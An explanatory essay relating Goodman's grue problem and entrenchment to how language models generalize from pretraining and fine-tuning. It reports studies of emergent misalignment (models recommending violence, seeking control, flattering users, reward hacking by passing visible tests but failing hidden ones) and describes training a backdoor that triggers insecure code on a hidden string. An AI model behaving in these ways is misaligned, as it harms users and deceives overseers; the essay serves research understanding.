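Most of the networks that learned to form questions started from random settings, so no earlier training could affect which rule they learned. The language models that people use are trained in stages. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) describes the first stage, *pretraining*, in which a model repeatedly predicts a hidden word, usually the next one, across a vast collection of text. If the model gave the actual word a probability of $q$, its error is $-\ln q$, which is about 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01 and 0.7 when $q$ is 0.5. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, often to teach a particular task.

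This history suggests a comparison with entrenchment. Each prediction of a word is a small projection, and a network may be more likely to generalize using a property that has helped with billions of predictions than one that has not, even when the fine-tuning examples fit both. The comparison could be wrong, because a network's design might determine how it generalizes, whatever text it was trained on. Pietsch thinks the assumptions built into the design concern how the network learns and not human language itself, which would mean that its preferences come mostly from the text. A direct test would be to keep the fine-tuning examples the same and change the pretraining text.

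### Grammatical and surface features

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran a test of this kind with RoBERTa, a model based on BERT. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of English text, from a million words to a billion, and also used the published model RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned all thirteen models to sort sentences into two groups.

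In one task, every training sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Sentences in the second group had neither property. A model could learn either a grammatical rule about the main verb or a surface rule about the word "the", and each test sentence had only one of the two properties. The researchers made twenty such tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length.

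A model cannot prefer a feature that it cannot detect, so the researchers first gave the models tasks in which only one feature mattered. Most of the models did almost perfectly, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on two of the grammatical features. On the ambiguous tasks, however, only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface rule. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule, to see how many it took to change the outcome:

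| Words of pretraining text | Share of unambiguous sentences at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | The change was already under way at 0% |

The models could detect most of the grammatical features long before they tended to generalize from them, which recalls Goodman's distinction between a familiar predicate and an entrenched one. Frequency alone does not explain this tendency. "The" is the most common word in English, yet RoBERTa-base usually relied on grammar instead, even though the presence of "the" fitted the training labels perfectly.

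The evidence for the comparison with entrenchment is incomplete. The researchers varied the size of the network as well as the amount of text, and RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. Preferences also depended on the pair of features. Most of the models ignored sentence length without any help, but they strongly preferred a rule about capital letters to a grammatical one.

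### Narrow examples and broad effects

Two rules that fit the same training data can also differ in breadth. A training set made up only of insecure code fits the rule "write insecure code", but it also fits the broader rule "do harm". Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on insecure code alone and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included recommending violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against the intentions of the people who built it.

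In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1, a later model. They asked every fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, a hundred times each, and had another model grade the answers. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce misaligned answers, so training on code was not enough to cause them.

Training on harmless examples can also lead to misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements of odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models gave some misaligned answers, whereas models trained on popular tastes did not. Betley and colleagues studied what they called "weird generalization" by training models on facts that are individually harmless but together suggest a particular persona, or consistent character.

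Domingues and colleagues tested the effect more systematically, with eight models and thirteen sets of training data. Twelve of these sets had a control set with the same questions but good answers. They tested the models on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any item on the same subject as the training data. Models trained on the control sets showed almost no misalignment.

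Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. An earlier study had found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more bad advice on other subjects. So these models may not all learn the same broad rule. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and other experiments have shown that results can depend heavily on the random seed.

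Models can also learn a property that researchers did not intend to teach. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that answer length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed enough to undo emergent misalignment. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, further training could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

### Why models learn the broad rule

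Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, "Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy", for the suggestion that the broad rule is a more "stable" solution for a network. The broad effect appears even when fine-tuning is restricted to a very small adjustment of the network. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the training schedule for one set of examples. They found no good run that produced a model that fitted the examples equally well and behaved better on other subjects.

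Like simplicity, ease of learning depends on how the learner represents the rules. The same researchers recorded the models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on what is already in the model, as the comparison with entrenchment would suggest, but this does not show that a long record of use made the difference.

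Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and then asked about others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, the two approximately satisfied

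$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical answers half the time will give unsafe answers about repairs 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 97.7%, the repair rate rises to 50%.

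The researchers also trained models to flatter users excessively. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted the results of all five models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predicting the results of a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so reducing the spread to other subjects also reduced learning of the training subject. Changing which layers were trained altered the slope. From medicine to repairs, it was 0.37 when the researchers trained only the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. The narrow rule is therefore easier to learn in some layers than in others. Flattery, however, spread to other subjects about as strongly as the models had learned it, whichever layers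 the researchers trained.

The five models may share these lines because they were pretrained on similar text, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary the pretraining. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied an earlier stage of training, though one much shorter than pretraining. They studied *system prompts*, instructions that come before a user's message and can assign the model a persona. Using 15 such prompts, two models and four behaviours, they fine-tuned 120 versions. The behaviours included mentioning goblins in every answer and *reward hacking*, here writing code that passes the tests the model can see but fails the hidden ones.

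Some behaviours stayed with the training prompt and others spread to all prompts. Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. A behaviour tended to spread further if the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its usual one. The correlation between narrowness and the distance between these two states was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

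To test whether closeness was a cause, they added an earlier stage of training. In it, a model with a "playful" prompt learned to respond to ordinary web text as it would without that prompt. A comparison group learned to respond as it would with an "amnesiac" prompt. Every model then learned the new behaviours under the playful prompt:

| Earlier training | Distance from usual state | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: flattery | Narrowness: reward hacking |
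|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt made like no prompt | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful prompt made like amnesiac prompt | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |

All the behaviours spread further after the first kind of earlier training, and reward hacking became as common under other prompts as under the playful one. So a model's training history can change what it projects from the same examples. But the earlier training did this by making the model's internal representations of two contexts more alike, which is closer to Quine's explanation, based on similarity, than to Goodman's, based on past projections.

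### The same answers in a different context

Tan and colleagues changed what a model learned by adding one sentence to its training examples. They took short mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish, in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these examples learned to use both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. The researchers then put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before each of the same examples. The model trained this way replied in English when tested without the prompt, but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model learned to reply in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

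The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in code also worked, but a closely matched one that mentioned only writing code did not.

*Anatomy of Post-Training (2026)* describes the effect as "explaining away". Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ before fine-tuning, and $\pi(y \mid x, s)$ the probability when an instruction $s$ comes first. The instruction accounts for

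$$A = \log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A model might give a particular Spanish answer with probability 0.001 when the prompt doesn't mention Spanish, and 0.5 when the prompt tells it to speak Spanish. To make that answer nearly certain, training must raise its probability about a thousandfold without the instruction, but only about twofold with it. Because the instruction already accounts for a factor of 500, training with it puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

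This resembles Frank Jackson's counterfactual condition, which rules out projecting the glint of polished diamonds to unpolished ones. If the answers are in Spanish only because of an instruction, they are poor evidence about how to answer without one. This can work without the model reasoning about counterfactuals, as long as the instruction makes the answers less surprising.

The effect of an instruction also depends on what the model has learned before. Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples kept the model from learning Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, although it had not worked before the first stage. Adding "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping it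 from learning capitals. The experiment supports the idea that earlier training shapes later projection, although the model had learned that Bob speaks Spanish rather than built up a long record of predictions.

The method also does not remove the unwanted behaviour entirely. A model trained on insecure code with a protective prompt could still give misaligned answers when a later prompt merely mentioned the security of its code. It may have learned to misbehave in certain contexts instead of everywhere.

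Researchers can also train a model to depend on context in this way deliberately. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure answers to requests that contained an unusual string of characters and 6,000 secure answers to requests that did not. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and good answers otherwise. If the cue were a date, the model's rule would be much like "grue", with one kind of behaviour for requests that seem to come from before *t* and another for later ones. But the model would learn this rule directly, because its training examples would include both kinds. Only someone who had not yet seen the model handle later dates would face Goodman's problem.

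### Testing for simplicity

Researchers can try to directly measure any preferences models have among hypotheses. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked models to explain facts about invented kinds of things. In one problem of this sort, rompuses and sarpers are both dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. A model could also explain the same facts with three hypotheses: rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy, and Jerry is rainy.

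The researchers scored each explanation by the average number of times a proof of the observations uses each of its hypotheses, divided by the same average for the simplest explanation. The single hypothesis about dalpists explains three facts and scores 1, while the three separate hypotheses explain one fact each and score 1/3. In a check with 100 questions, the higher-scoring explanation matched the preference of most human judges 79% of the time.

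All the models did well when there was only one level of kinds and one hypothesis to find. With more levels and several hypotheses, they often found an explanation that covered every observation but was not the simplest. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, did better than an older model, but they too found an explanation that covered the observations more often than they found the simplest one.

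Some answers reversed the relation between two kinds or mentioned things that were not in the problem, which suggests that the models lost track of the facts. The results therefore may not show a preference for complicated hypotheses. The score also measures simplicity only in the language of the question, which contains no words like "grue". A new word for "rompus or sarper or Jerry" would turn the three hypotheses into one.

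### Inferring a model's prior probabilities

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to test models without giving them evidence for any answer. They used the shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of 3 turns "a" into "d". They gave models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Since no shift turns a random string into a message, any consistent preference for particular shifts must come from the model.

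For each string, they recorded the log-probability of every answer and subtracted that of one reference answer. They modeled these differences for string $i$ as $y_i = u + \delta_i + \text{noise}$, where $u$ is the preference common to all strings and $\delta_i$ is the effect of the evidence in the string. With random strings, $\delta_i$ is zero, so the best estimate of $u$ is close to the average of the $y_i$. Converting this estimate back into probabilities gives the inferred prior.

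None of the three small models treated the shifts equally. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured small shifts, and the larger version strongly favoured a single one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more evenly and gave more of it to large shifts.

A preference for the shift that people have used most would look much like entrenchment, but a model might tend to produce certain numerals whatever the question. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency when models estimated quantities from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, the models' probabilities were uneven and could be concentrated on multiples of ten. Fine-tuning on answers calculated with Bayes' rule brought the probabilities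 closer to the correct distribution. Asking for the same shifts under different labels would help to distinguish a preference among hypotheses from a preference among numerals.

Cheng and colleagues use their prior to summarize the models' behaviour over a list of answers that the experimenters supply, without claiming that the models reason by Bayes' rule. If the list contained "green" and "grue", the method could show which answer a model favoured, but not whether the model would have produced either one unprompted.

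### Impossible languages

Some of a model's preferences are present before training. Linguists call a language *impossible* if it breaks a constraint that they think all human languages obey, for example by having grammatical rules based on word order alone. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it that were meant to be impossible. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored that study, report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that all the altered versions were harder to learn than English. They were answering critics who said the study had found only two of them to be harder.

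Since these models had no earlier training, their difficulties must have come from the design of the networks and the way they learn. This counts against the idea, which the comparison with entrenchment might suggest, that the training text alone determines how a model generalizes. Futrell and Mahowald mention *information locality*, a bias towards languages in which words that help to predict one another are close together. Such a bias can suit human language without being specific to it. However, the study measured how hard each language was to learn, not which rule a model would follow if its training text fitted two.

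Critics argue that models able to learn impossible languages are too unlike people to reveal anything about human learning. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people can learn such languages too. In a 2003 experiment, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Futrell and Mahowald also argue that the biases of large networks are mostly soft, meaning they make some rules harder to learn without excluding them. If so, a network's design does not rule out grue-like rules, and examples can overcome its bias toward other rules, as they did for the model that misbehaved only when its input contained a certain string.
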